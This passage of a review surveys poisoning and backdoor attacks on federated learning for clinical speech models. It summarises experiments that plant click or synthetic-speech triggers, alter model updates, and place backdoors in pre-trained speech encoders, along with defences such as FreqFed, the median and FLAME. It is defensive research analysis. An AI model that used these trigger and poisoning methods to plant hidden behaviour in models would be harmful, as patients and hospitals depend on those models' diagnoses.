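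The pruning rule would work poorly in a small federation. It rounds the number of discarded sites down, so with three hospitals it discards none unless the operator sets the share to at least a third. If the operator sets a third for both the sites closest to the average and those furthest from it, only one hospital remains for each layer, and it can be the corrupt one. Suppose two honest hospitals send 0.2 and 1.4 for a one-parameter layer, and a corrupt one sends −0.9. The average is 0.23, so the rule discards 0.2 as the closest value and 1.4 as the furthest, and uses −0.9. The median would have been 0.2.

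The paper's proof that training converges assumes that pruning leaves only sites close to the average, but a corrupt site can shift that average.

### Backdoors in federated speaker recognition

Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024) studied deliberate attacks in *FreqFed*. Their speech experiment tested speaker verification, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person, on TIMIT, a corpus of read English. The attackers planted a backdoor either by poisoning training recordings alone or by also altering the model updates.

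The defence treats each site's parameters as if they were a signal:

1. The server applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a set of numbers as a sum of slow and fast waves. The same transform turns a mel spectrogram into MFCCs.
2. It keeps only the slower waves, which carry most of the signal's energy.
3. It compares the sites by the angle between their slow components and groups similar sites together.
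4. It averages the updates in the largest group and discards the rest.

The idea is that neural networks learn broad patterns first, and that these patterns appear in the slow components. A backdoor forces the network to learn an extra pattern, which should shift those components. In the table, the share refers to recordings for data poisoning and to sites for altered updates. Backdoor success is the share of recordings with the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer.

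| Attack | Share | Backdoor success, undefended | Backdoor success, FreqFed | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 20% | 82.2% | 0% | 96.4% | 91.0% | 96.2% |
| | 30% | 86.5% | 0% | 96.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |
| | 49% | 84.7% | 0% | 96.2% | 92.9% | 95.3% |
| Altered updates | 20% | 99.7% | 0% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| | 30% | 100% | 0% | 96.3% | 91.9% | 95.1% |
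| | 49% | 100% | 0% | 96.1% | 94.0% | 94.9% |

FreqFed stopped every backdoor in this experiment. Against altered updates, its accuracy was about one point lower than without an attack. Without a defense, the backdoors lowered ordinary accuracy by two to five points, so an operator who knew what accuracy to expect might have noticed them. Like the median and Krum, FreqFed can fail once half the sites are corrupt.

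The team also tested wrong labels, though only on images. When 49% of sites randomly changed their labels, accuracy on photographs of ten kinds of object fell from 77.3% to 35.8%. FreqFed restored it to 77.1%, compared with 50.6% for the median and 45.4% for Krum. The team then simulated an attacker who knew how the defence worked and trained the poisoned models to imitate the slow components of the honest ones, but FreqFed still excluded the poisoned models.

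These results are impressive, but the explanation for the speech result is doubtful. Fereidooni and colleagues suggest that the poisoned models stood out because the attacker had hidden the trigger in the low frequencies of the audio. But the frequency of a sound has no obvious connection with the frequency of a pattern across a table of parameters. The order of the units in a hidden layer is also arbitrary, and reordering them consistently would change the table's low-frequency components without changing the model's predictions. Comparing the sites' models can still work because they all start from the same shared model, but it is harder to predict when the comparison will fail.

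Clinical sites differ more than TIMIT's speakers, who all read English sentences. The image tests are somewhat reassuring, because FreqFed kept the honest sites together even when each held only one kind of picture. But a 49% share of corrupt sites implies a federation of dozens. With three hospitals, one of them corrupt, the largest group can have only two honest members. FreqFed would then work only if, for example, a Czech and a German hospital resembled each other more than either resembled the corrupt one.

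*Sample-Independent Federated Learning Backdoor Attack in Speaker Recognition* (Xu, Xu and Zhang, 2024) showed in a federated system that backdoors need not involve altered recordings.

### Attacks on finished voice disorder detectors

The only attack on clinical voice models in this group of studies took place after training and did not affect the models, so it was not poisoning. In *Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning-Based Voice Disorder Detection Systems*, Perelli, Panzino and colleagues (2024) trained six detectors on unaltered recordings of healthy people and people with disorders such as vocal fold polyps. They then changed healthy test recordings so that the detectors would classify them as pathological.

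The recordings came from two collections, one with 200 samples and one with 520, each half healthy. Before the attack, the detectors correctly classified 70–90% of the healthy recordings as healthy. Adding a loud low tone reduced this to below 40% in some tests. Shifting the pitch had a smaller effect. Attackers who knew a model's parameters could fool some detectors with very small changes, especially detectors built on a network first trained on photographs. A fifth of each collection was held back for testing, which left only about 20 healthy test recordings in the smaller one, so its percentages are rough.

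Even so, the results are somewhat relevant to training data. Perelli and colleagues note that similar changes in tone and pitch can occur without an attack. One of their tones was at 50 Hz, the frequency of the mains hum that poorly shielded equipment can add to recordings in Europe. A detector that reacts strongly to hum when in use could probably also learn to rely on it during training, as in the earlier example of the humming microphone, though the study didn't test this.

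The attack also made healthy voices appear ill. The team's examples include a person who loses a job offer or pays more for insurance as a result. An attacker with access to the person's recordings could do this without joining a federation, and no rule for combining updates would prevent it.

### Backdoors in centrally trained speech models

In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained a network to identify 5,994 people from interview recordings and used everyday clicking sounds as backdoor triggers. When they poisoned only 0.85% of the training segments, the network identified the speaker as the attacker's chosen person in 97.5% of test recordings with the click. Its accuracy on ordinary recordings was 92.14%, compared with 92.17% for a model trained without poisoned data, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

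The team also planted 50 backdoors at once, each with its own click and its own target. This required poisoning 16.6% of the segments, and the average success rate fell to 66%. Ordinary accuracy was still 91.1%. When click volume varied during training, quiet clicks worked less often than loud ones. The team added all the clicks digitally, so the experiment doesn't show whether a click made in a real room would work as well.

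Attacking emotion recognition took much more poisoned data. Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, used a snippet of synthetic speech as the trigger and labelled every recording that contained it "angry". They adapted four pre-trained speech networks, including wav2vec 2.0, to emotion datasets in four languages. With 60% of the training recordings poisoned, the models labelled test recordings containing the trigger "angry" an average of 96% of the time in Arabic, 79% in English, 75% in French and 47% in Mandarin. These averages come from the paper's results table, but its text gives higher averages for French, English and Mandarin.

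If three hospitals held equal amounts of data, one of them could poison at most a third of the total. On the English recordings, the attack on wav2vec 2.0 had to poison about 40% of the data to reach a success rate of 80%, and attacks on the other networks had to poison more. A single hospital might therefore only be able to plant a backdoor of this kind that works some of the time, although the abstract describes the poisoning ratios as low.

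The success rates also include recordings of people who really were angry. If the three Arabic emotions were equally common, a perfect model without a backdoor would score 33% on this measure. A perfect disease detector without a backdoor would score 50% if tested on equal numbers of patients and healthy people. A study of such a detector would have to count only the recordings whose correct answer differs from the one the attacker wants.

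Ordinary accuracy averaged 84.6% for poisoning shares up to 60%, compared with 87.0% for clean models. The drop was close to zero for Arabic and 4.6 points for English. When every training recording contained the trigger, accuracy on the English dataset fell to between 22% and 29%.

### Finding poisoned recordings before training

An organisation that holds the audio can search it for triggers before training. In *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems*, Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2025) developed such a check for systems that let people log in by voice. They planted triggers in all the recordings of 5% of accounts and replaced half the recordings in another 5% with an attacker's voice.

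Their check has two stages. The first flags accounts with unusual pitch or unusually strong high frequencies. The second uses a neural network trained on labelled examples of clean, triggered and replaced recordings, and classifies each account by majority vote. The reported backdoor success rate was 4.2% on one dataset, 11.1% on another and 15.2% on the two combined. The network also found 93–95% of the accounts with replaced recordings.

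The paper compares its success rates with 95–100% for an undefended system, but that baseline comes from earlier work with shorter recordings. The experiment doesn't measure how often the same backdoors would have succeeded without the check. The second dataset had 204 test accounts, so if 5% of them contained triggers, one missed account would change the rate by about ten points. The network was also tested on the same attacks it was trained to find, so the results are weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar trigger.

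False alarms would be a serious problem in a clinic. On the second dataset, only 68% of the accounts flagged for replaced recordings were corrupt. Mohammadi and colleagues suspect that noise or unusual vocal behaviour caused some of the errors in the first stage. Parkinson's disease and depression change pitch, so a check designed for healthy voices might also flag patients, and deleting their recordings would remove examples that a disease detector needs.

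In a federation, each hospital would have to run the check on its own recordings. This could catch an outsider's tampering or a faulty microphone, but a dishonest hospital could skip the check or falsify the result.

Repairing a model after training seems less reliable. According to the paper's summary of earlier work, this type of backdoor still worked about 45% of the time after further training on clean data, and about 65% of the time after inactive units were removed from the network. Personalising a shared model by training it further on a hospital's own patients may therefore not remove a backdoor.

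### How far the results apply to patients' speech

The amount of poisoned data in these experiments is hard to translate to a clinical study. In the speaker recognition experiment, the poisoned data was 1,062 segments, or 0.85% of the training data. The same share of the three Parkinson's corpora would be about three speakers, while 1,062 is almost three times the number of speakers they contain. The experiments don't show whether the share or the absolute number matters more. The amount needed also seems to depend heavily on the task, the trigger and the model, since it was less than 1% for speaker recognition and 40% or more for emotion recognition.

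Counting the segments labeled with each speaker would have easily exposed the poisoning in the speaker recognition data, because an average speaker had about 21 segments and the attack added 1,062 false ones to a single speaker. Counting labels would not expose poisoning in the data for a detector that uses only the labels "patient" and "healthy", because each label already covers a large part of the data.

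Random label errors also do more damage when there are only two labels. If half the labels in a set of 35 commands are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the correct word still has 50% of the labels for a given sound, while each wrong word has about 1.5%. With four emotions, each wrong label has about 17%. With two diagnoses, the correct and the wrong label would each have 50%, and the model would have nothing to learn. The 77% accuracy that FedMLAC reached on commands with half the labels wrong therefore doesn't show that a disease detector would work at the same error rate.

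A backdoor may also be easier to plant when a model has only two possible answers. In one experiment on French speech with seven emotion labels, the trigger reduced the share of correct answers from about 81% to 2%, but the wrong answers were spread over several emotions, so an attacker who wanted "angry" would have only partly succeeded. In a disease detector with two answers, every wrong answer for a patient with the disease would be "healthy", so an attacker who wanted that result would only need to make the model wrong.

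All these experiments measured damage against labels that the researchers treated as correct. Hospitals' diagnoses are less certain. Suppose a share $e$ of the diagnoses in a two-class test set is wrong at random. A model with true accuracy $A$ will then appear to have an accuracy of

$$A(1-e) + (1-A)\,e,$$

provided its own mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels. With 10% wrong diagnoses, a fall in true accuracy from 80% to 70% would look like a fall from 74% to 66%. Systematic errors are worse. If a hospital misses the same mild cases in its training and test data, a model that also misses them will appear to be right.

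Keeping a pre-trained speech network fixed also changes the attack. Huang and colleagues trained the speech networks themselves on poisoned recordings, so the networks could learn to respond to the trigger. The three-language Parkinson's study kept its speech network fixed and trained a small network on the embeddings. A trigger would work in that setup only if it already changed the embeddings enough for the small network to detect.

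A short sound could still do that, because the study's summary statistics include the maximum. A click that affects 2% of a recording has little effect on the average, but it could determine the maximum if it produces a strong enough response. Nobody appears to have tested whether this is enough to create a backdoor in a clinical speech model.

The fixed network could also contain a backdoor before any hospital downloads it. Fortier and colleagues used embeddings from a backdoored network to verify people who were not in its training data. Up to 90% of impersonation attempts succeeded when the person being impersonated sounded very similar to the target in the training data. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) studies larger systems, in which an audio encoder passes its output to a language model, and reports that a simple poisoning attack can affect the system from end to end. For transcription,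 the attack poisoned 5% of the training examples.

In a federation, every hospital would download the same backdoored network and use it to compute embeddings. Robust aggregation couldn't detect the backdoor, because the hospitals would send the server only the small networks they had trained themselves, and every hospital could have trained its network honestly.

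## Poisoning experiments on other medical data and in large benchmarks

None of the speech experiments tested the case that matters most for a clinical federation, in which one hospital out of a handful is corrupted. Researchers have tested this case with medical images. Others have run much larger tests on handwritten digits and photographs, comparing attacks and defences under many conditions.

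### One corrupted hospital out of four

Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) tested a model that turns a brain MRI scan into a synthetic CT scan for planning radiotherapy. Four centres, each with 14 to 29 patients, trained the model for 20 rounds in a simulated federation. A fifth centre, with 23 patients, served only as an outside test.

The team corrupted one centre at a time by blending random noise into its MRI and CT scans. The percentage is the share of noise in each image, so an image at the 100% level contained only noise. The table shows the average error at the fifth centre in Hounsfield units, a scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. Without corruption, the error was 107 with plain averaging and 109 with the median.

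| Corrupted centre | Patients | Average, 10% noise | Average, 50% | Average, 100% | Median, 10% noise | Median, 50% | Median, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 111 | 122 | 192 | 111 | 116 | 115 |
| B | 14 | 104 | 117 | 223 | 108 | 115 | 111 |
| C | 21 | 119 | 180 | 624 | 109 | 119 | 124 |
| D | 29 | 121 | 207 | 787 | 109 | 114 | 131 |

With plain averaging, pure noise at the smallest centre, B, doubled the error, and pure noise at the largest, D, multiplied it by seven. If the weights followed patient numbers, D had about twice the weight of B, but its noise added almost six times as much error.

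The median prevented most of this damage. It also did little harm when no centre was corrupt, raising the error by less than five units at four of the five centres and lowering it by ten at the smallest. This is encouraging because the centres used different scanners, and in theory a median can discard useful information when honest sites differ. But all the centres performed the same task and prepared their images in the same way, so they probably differed less than clinics recording speech in different languages.

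Raggio and colleagues warn that 10% noise may be hard to distinguish from natural differences between centres, so an attacker could slowly do damage without being noticed. Their results are somewhat more reassuring. When either of the two larger centres added 10% noise, every other centre had a lower error with the median than with the average. When a smaller centre did so, neither rule's error changed much. But the four training centres probably had only three to six test patients each, so differences of a few units there could be due to chance.

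The study also tested privacy. An attacker who already had a patient's scans could infer whether a centre had trained on them by calculating how the scans would change the model and comparing that change with the centre's real update. The attack achieved an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99 even though each update drew on roughly 10 to 20 patients, whereas the speech experiments mostly attacked updates from single speakers. If the comparison scans came from other centres, the result may partly reflect differences between scanners. Attempts to rebuild the images recovered only rough outlines.

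Secure aggregation lowered the attack's AUC to between 0.23 and 0.56 and barely affected image quality. The team calls these AUCs near random, but an attacker who knew to reverse the guesses that scored 0.23 would score 0.77. A federation also can't simply add median aggregation, because the median requires the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

### A weaker test on health records

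Alruwaili and Moulahi (2026), in *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, simulated ten sites holding 569 records of breast tumours. With two malicious sites, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 82% under label flipping, 84% under a backdoor and 75% under altered updates. Their framework filters suspicious updates, applies a robust rule and records a fingerprint of each update on a blockchain, a shared log that is hard to change. It restored accuracy to between 91% and 93%.

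These figures are weak evidence. The paper says the attack success rates "were adjusted to scientifically realistic values" and calls the detection scores "expected", so neither set is a direct measurement. The test group also had only 86 people.

The damage from label flipping is also surprisingly large. The listed settings suggest that the two sites flipped 30% of their labels for benign tumours, which would be at most 6% of all labels if the sites were equal in size. Flipping 6% would move the diagnostic cut-off only from 0.50 to about 0.47, by the earlier calculation for one-sided errors. The blockchain can verify that nobody changed an update after a hospital sent it, but not that the hospital's diagnoses were right.

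### Faults without an attacker

*ASMR* (Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay, 2024) distinguishes malicious sites from unreliable ones, which send bad updates because of a broken device or poor images. The researchers simulated ten sites, three of them faulty, that classified images of bowel tissue. Some faulty sites trained on images with added blood cells or grease spots, contamination that could occur in an honest laboratory. Others attacked by adding noise to their updates or reversing them. Two of the three researchers later designed LIGHTYEAR, the system in which hospitals test each other's models.

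Without a defence, reversed updates reduced the model's accuracy to chance. The spoiled images lowered accuracy by 50–60%, and the noisy updates by 20–30%. An unintentional fault can therefore do more harm than a mild attack, although the team chose image faults severe enough to have this effect.

Their defence looks for updates that point in an unusual direction:

1. The server scales every site's parameters to the same length and measures the angles between them.
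2. It gives each site an outlier score, which is high when the site lies further from the others than they lie from one another.
3. It sorts the scores, finds the largest gap and discards every site above it.
4. It averages the rest.

With three faulty sites in every round, this defence and MultiKrum both kept accuracy at 93.1% despite the spoiled images. A second test used four unreliable sites, each of which sent a faulty update 75% of the time. Accuracy stayed at 93.4% with the new defence but fell to 62.1% with MultiKrum. MultiKrum always discarded three sites, so one bad update got through whenever all four were faulty, which would happen in about a third of rounds. Real faults can be just as irregular, for example when a clinic uses a bad microphone only on some days.

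The largest-gap rule has its own drawback because it discards at least one site even when every site is honest. The experiment could hardly reveal this, since more than 99% of rounds would contain a faulty site and the team gave all ten sites similar data. In a federation of one German, one Spanish and one Czech hospital, the rule might in every round discard whichever hospital differed most from the other two.

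The operator can't tell from an outlier score whether a fault is deliberate, and has to call the hospital to find out. The right response depends on the answer, because an honest hospital can repair its equipment, correct its labels and rejoin. Unlike an equipment fault, an attacker may also adapt when the server changes its rule.

Konstantin and colleagues assume that bad updates are independent and so don't resemble one another. Honest mistakes can violate this assumption too. If two clinics bought the same poor microphone or used the same mistaken diagnostic criteria, they could send similar bad updates, and each update would make the other look normal.

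### A comparison of 17 defences

Most papers test a new defence against a few attacks chosen by its designers. Zhang and colleagues instead ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs of objects. They used two training procedures and data that was either similar or uneven across participants, for a total of 2,040 combinations.

The table gives averages for some of the defences. The accuracy columns, where higher is better, cover attacks that alter updates. The success columns, where lower is better, cover label flipping and backdoors, including some that also alter updates. DnC, short for "divide and conquer", finds the direction in which the updates differ most and discards those furthest along it.

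| Rule | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, photographs | Attack success, digits | Attack success, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| MultiKrum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
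| Bucketing | 38.5% | 41.1% | 81.2% | 63.1% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

A mathematical guarantee was a poor predictor of how well a rule did in these results. On the digits, Krum, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean did worse than the plain average against altered updates. Bucketing did worst of the listed rules in every column, although Karimireddy and colleagues designed it for heterogeneous data and reported good results. This may be partly because each bad update spoils the average of its whole group.

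The median, which also worked well for the MRI scans, was the best of the classical rules against altered updates, but it barely helped against label flipping and backdoors on photographs. MultiKrum was stronger than the median against those two attacks and weaker against altered updates. A hospital federation worried about all these attacks would need to test several rules on its own model, and it would be sensible to include FLAME.

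FLTrust achieved its high accuracy when the server had clean data from the same distribution as the sites' data, a condition few clinical federations could meet.

Simple label flipping was one of the weaker attacks. Averaged over the defences, it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on the digits and 1.1 on the photographs. A basic backdoor lowered accuracy by 0.9 and 1.5 points respectively, but worked 73–74% of the time. The label-flipping result is weak evidence of how mislabelled patients would affect a disease detector, because these tasks had ten classes and a disease detector has only two.

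The training schedule also matters. Altered updates did more harm when sites exchanged updates after every step, while most backdoors worked better when sites trained for longer between exchanges. The two set-ups also seem to have had different numbers of sites, so the schedule may not explain the whole difference. If it does, frequent exchange makes speech recognition more vulnerable to altered updates, although it also brought federated training close to central training on dysarthric speech.

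### What uneven data does to attack and detection

In the same benchmark, uneven data helped some attackers greatly. The MinMax attack, for example, sends the most harmful false update that is no further from any honest update than the two most different honest updates are from each other. If two honest hospitals send 0.9 and 1.1, the attacker has a range of 0.2, which grows to 1.2 if uneven data leads them to send 0.2 and 1.4 instead.

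When sites exchanged updates after every step, models trained on the digits under the MinMax attack averaged 87.2% accuracy across the defences if sites had similar data, and 27.6% if the data was uneven. Without an attack, uneven data lowered accuracy only from 96.9% to 93.7%. Uneven data also made much less difference under attack on photographs when sites trained for longer between exchanges, with accuracy of 73.9% for similar data and 71.7% for uneven data.

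Uneven data didn't always help cruder attacks. Random noise in the updates, for example, did less harm on the digits when the data were uneven. Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern for backdoors, so the benchmark doesn't confirm the earlier studies in which varied data made backdoors easier to plant.

Uneven data reduced detection accuracy more consistently, lowering it for every defence against altered updates. Only FLTrust kept an average accuracy of about 80%. The next best, including DnC and norm clipping, averaged around 66%.

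The benchmark made the data uneven by giving sites different proportions of each class, as when a neurology clinic has many patients and a research centre has many healthy volunteers. It didn't model hospitals that differ in language or microphone, a kind of difference that Zhang and colleagues say researchers have neglected.

### The dispute over realistic attackers

Researchers disagree about how well such results apply to real systems. The debate dates to *Back to the Drawing Board*, a 2022 security conference paper by Shejwalkar and colleagues. They had objected to the large share of attackers in earlier experiments and tested what happens with far fewer.

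Their largest simulation had 34,000 participants who trained a model to recognise handwriting, with 50 chosen at random for each round. In one attack, about 34 participants (0.1%) trained on wrong labels. In another, about three (0.01%) altered their updates. The paper's introduction reports accuracy losses of 2 points for wrong labels and 10 for altered updates, but its results section reports about 5 for wrong labels and 2 for altered updates. Either way, plain averaging still worked under attacks that earlier theory predicted would ruin it. With norm clipping or another robust rule, most attacks reduced accuracy by less than one point even when 1% of participants were malicious.

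Random selection explains much of this. If 34 of 34,000 participants are bad, a random round of 50 has a 95% chance of including none of them, and honest participants can repair the damage between attacks.

The team's measure of damage also favours the optimistic conclusion. They compared the best accuracy the model reached at any point in training, with and without an attack, so a model that an attacker ruined near the end could still score well. An operator would benefit from the earlier, better version only by testing the model regularly and keeping old copies.

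Zhang and colleagues object that the 2022 paper considered only a few malicious participants and left the effect of larger groups unclear. This is a little unfair, since the paper tested groups in which up to 10% of participants were malicious. Their own benchmark increased the number of attackers from 5 to 24 out of 50. With this increase, accuracy under reversed updates fell by about 35%, while backdoors succeeded more often but hardly changed accuracy.

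*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reaches conclusions closer to those of the 2022 paper. The researchers simulated 100 devices, 1–10% of them malicious, and the server chose ten at random each round. Attackers could not see honest updates or multiply their own, devices varied in speed, and some lost their connection. The tests covered images, text and tables, with no defence beyond plain averaging.

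The study found that idealised experiments often overstate the risk. Under practical conditions, attacks became less stable and depended more on the dataset, and several lost their effect or visibly damaged the model's ordinary accuracy. The study also improved the measurement by averaging results over the last tenth of training and reporting how much they fluctuated.

Two of their calculations show why many published attacks would fail against phones. Some attacks need four of the ten devices in every round to be malicious. To have a 99% chance of that in a given round, an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 devices. Other attacks need the same device to take part in five rounds in a row, and the chance of that is one in 100,000.

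Chen and colleagues also surveyed 14 software platforms for federated learning and found that 11 listed no defence against poisoning. They see this as a sign of a gap between research and practice. A company may have chosen the fastest and simplest method, so the finding doesn't show that leaving out defences is safe.

### Three to ten hospitals

The arguments about random selection don't apply to a small hospital federation, because every hospital normally takes part in every round. The table compares the federations without accounting for lost connections.

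| Federation | Bad participants | Share | Rounds that include a bad participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34,000 participants, 50 per round | 34 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 100 devices, 10 per round | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 devices, 10 per round | 10 | 10% | 67% |
| Ten hospitals | 1 | 10% | 100% |
| Three hospitals | 1 | 33% | 100% |

One bad hospital is therefore enough to create the conditions that the 2022 paper called unrealistic for phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that poisoned data had no effect when the participants were organisations such as hospitals, even with plain averaging. But their example has 50 organisations and, at its most concentrated, puts all the corrupted patients in one of them, or 2% of the sites. The MRI experiment corrupted one centre in four, also through its data alone, and the model became unusable. That experiment used pure noise, a much cruder fault than wrong labels,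 so the share of sites may not explain the whole difference.

Their argument that altered updates are unlikely among hospitals is stronger, because an outsider would have to stay undetected throughout training and would risk prosecution, though no experiment here measures how often such attacks happen. A small federation therefore has more reason to prepare for accidental faults than for sabotage, but a single case of either could do serious harm.

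Some practical advice from the large-scale studies is less relevant to a small federation. Shejwalkar and colleagues prefer simple clipping partly because Krum and similar rules compare every pair of updates, which means about 12.5 million comparisons for 5,000 phones. Ten hospitals need only 45, so the amount of computation is no reason to avoid those rules. Their recommendation to limit how much data each participant can contribute still applies. It would contain the damage from a misreported count, and the MRI results suggest that giving extra weight to a corrupted site can do serious harm.

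The size of the damage is harder to generalize to speech. The MRI model learned to predict a value for every point in an image, and noise in the training scans corrupted all those values. A Parkinson's detector learns one label per person, so a hospital with a faulty microphone might supply useless recordings with correct diagnoses. That would probably do less harm than noise in both the recordings and the diagnoses. The MRI experiment doesn't cover the opposite case, in which a hospital supplies perfect recordings with wrong diagnoses.

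## Threat analyses and the record of real programmes

Poisoning experiments measure how much corrupt data can damage a model, but not how often a hospital's data become corrupt or how long a working federation would take to notice. The evidence on those questions is weaker than a controlled experiment. It comes from threat analyses, which describe how an attack might unfold, and from programmes that have tried to link hospitals.

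### Eight hypothetical attacks

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) draws on 41 security studies to construct eight attack scenarios for health care AI. In one, a hospital insider makes a radiology model miss pneumonia in certain groups of patients. In another, a vendor sells hospitals a pre-trained model that contains a backdoor.

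None of the eight scenarios describes a real incident. The team graded its confidence in each one. None received the top grade, which required direct support from studies relevant to health care. Five received a medium grade because they rest on studies in related fields, and three received a low grade.

The federated scenario has a medium grade. In it, an attacker takes over one of 20 to 50 hospitals that are training a model to classify tissue samples, and sends altered updates. The shared model then misclassifies rare cancers at every hospital. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that it would take more than a year to discover the attack.

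This attacker is stronger than those in most of the other scenarios, where insiders can only change data they handle in their normal jobs. The scenario therefore has little bearing on a hospital with wrong diagnoses but working software.

### Whether a few hundred samples are enough

Abtahi and colleagues claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a model however large its dataset is, usually with a success rate of at least 60%. In their example, 50 hospitals contribute 20,000 samples each, and one hospital inserts 250 poisoned samples, which make up 1.25% of its own data but 0.025% of the total.

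They explain this by repetition. Training usually passes through the data three to five times, so the 250 poisoned samples account for 750 to 1,250 exposures in total. But the model sees each clean sample just as often, so repetition alone can't explain why the clean data don't outweigh the poison. A better explanation, given earlier for backdoors, is that no clean sample contains the trigger.

That explanation works for an artificial trigger, such as a click added to a recording. It doesn't work for the paper's opening example, in which 250 poisoned images out of a million cause a model to miss early lung cancer in particular demographic groups. Honest hospitals also hold correctly labelled images from those groups.

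Suppose the million images include 1,000 early cancers from one group, and an insider adds 250 more labelled healthy. A fifth of the similar images then have the wrong label, and the cut-off rises from 0.50 to 0.63 by the earlier formula for one-sided errors. The model would miss more cancers in that group but would still flag the clear cases. With 10,000 correctly labelled cancers, the same 250 images would raise the cut-off only to 0.51. The size of the whole dataset matters less here than the number of similar cases, so rare diseases and small groups of patients are most at risk.

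The sample counts also come mostly from other kinds of model. The paper's summary of the evidence covers language models, image classifiers and agents that learn from rewards, but no speech models. Most of the image results come from standard sets of everyday photographs. For federated training, the summary gives a figure of 250 samples from one malicious site, but it cites the same study of poisoning during instruction tuning that it cites for ordinary language models.

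The amount of poisoned data needed in the speech experiments described earlier varied greatly between tasks, so they don't support a fixed number. In a small clinical study, 250 poisoned speakers would also be hard to hide, because the three Parkinson's corpora have only 376 speakers in total. Poisoned recordings are easier to hide than poisoned speakers, because one person can supply many. The current release of Bridge2AI-Voice, described by Bensoussan and colleagues, has about 35 recordings per participant, so seven people could supply about 250.

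### Who is responsible, and how long discovery takes

Abtahi and colleagues argue that federated learning makes it hard to tell which hospital caused a fault, because hospitals cannot inspect each other's data and the error seems to come from the collaboration itself. The problem is serious in their federation of 20 to 50 sites, especially if secure aggregation hides the individual updates.

A small federation can find the source of an error by retraining the model without each hospital in turn and checking which omission removes the error. This takes one extra training run per hospital, which is practical for three hospitals but less so for 50. The method could fail if two hospitals shared the same fault, and it requires every hospital to cooperate, possibly including the one at fault.

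The paper describes robust aggregation rules as inadequate against sophisticated attackers but recommends them as the primary defence in the federated scenario. These positions are compatible if the rules mainly stop crude attacks and unintentional faults, which is roughly what the MRI experiment with one corrupted centre found.

The detection times are experts' guesses. The abstract gives a common range of 6 to 12 months, the results give 6 to 24, and the conclusion gives "often 12-24+ months". The team also assumed detection within 12 to 24 months when projecting harm to patients, so that range is partly an input to the analysis.

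A hospital could estimate its own detection time from how quickly it confirms diagnoses. A test on 50 patients could detect the drop in sensitivity calculated earlier for a relabelled Czech site. A clinic that confirms ten new Parkinson's diagnoses a month would have 50 patients after five months, but for a disease it sees twice a year, it would need 25 years.

The third reason Abtahi and colleagues give for slow detection is privacy law, which they argue discourages hospitals from searching for suspicious patterns across patients. They acknowledge that both HIPAA and the GDPR permit such analysis for health care operations and legitimate security purposes, and describe the difficulties as operational hurdles. Each hospital in a federation can still compare its recordings with its own patients' records. Comparing patients across hospitals is harder, and the federation would need to agree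 on a legal basis for it before a problem arose.

Their fake-patient scenario is the most relevant to speech data. An attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms, which AI note-taking software records as genuine. The team estimates a cost of $20,000 to $200,000, but knows of no precedent and has low confidence in the scenario. A speech dataset that accepted self-reported diagnoses would be open to a similar attack. Bridge2AI-Voice mostly recruits patients at specialty clinics and records diagnoses that clinicians have confirmed, so an impostor would also have to fool the clinician.

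As a defence, the paper proposes running several different models side by side and investigating unusual disagreements between them. Two of its four authors helped design this system, called MEDLEY, and nobody has validated it for detecting poisoning. A hospital could try a simple version by keeping its local model and comparing it with the shared one. The hospital would first need to measure how often the two normally disagree, because federated training can change which mistakes a model makes even without an attack.

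The analysis is most useful as a list of places to check. The success rates and detection times it gives are too uncertain for a hospital to use in estimating its own risk.

### The record of incidents

Abtahi and colleagues cite no documented case of poisoning in a working medical federation. Their main real-world precedent is the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in a software company's updates and reached thousands of organisations. That attack involved ordinary software and no training data, but it is relevant to the pre-trained speech networks that hospitals download.

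A lack of known cases is weak evidence that poisoning is rare. A hospital that notices more missed diagnoses may blame a change in its patients or equipment, and a report of them might not identify corrupted training data as the cause. Abtahi and colleagues want regulators to create a way to report suspected manipulation of medical AI.

Accidental faults in speech data are much better documented than deliberate tampering. For version 4.0.0 of Bridge2AI-Voice, released in 2026, Bensoussan and colleagues ran every recording through a new automated review, which located the requested task, measured the sound quality and compared transcripts from two speech recognisers. They excluded 5,752 recordings, about 18% of the previous version. Nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with them.

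A federation could run the same kind of review at every hospital, and the team has published its processing software. The review could detect a faulty microphone or a patient who did the wrong task, but not a wrong diagnosis. It might also discard too many recordings of people with severe dysarthria, because speech recognisers often disagree about what these speakers said.

### What became of the federated voice project

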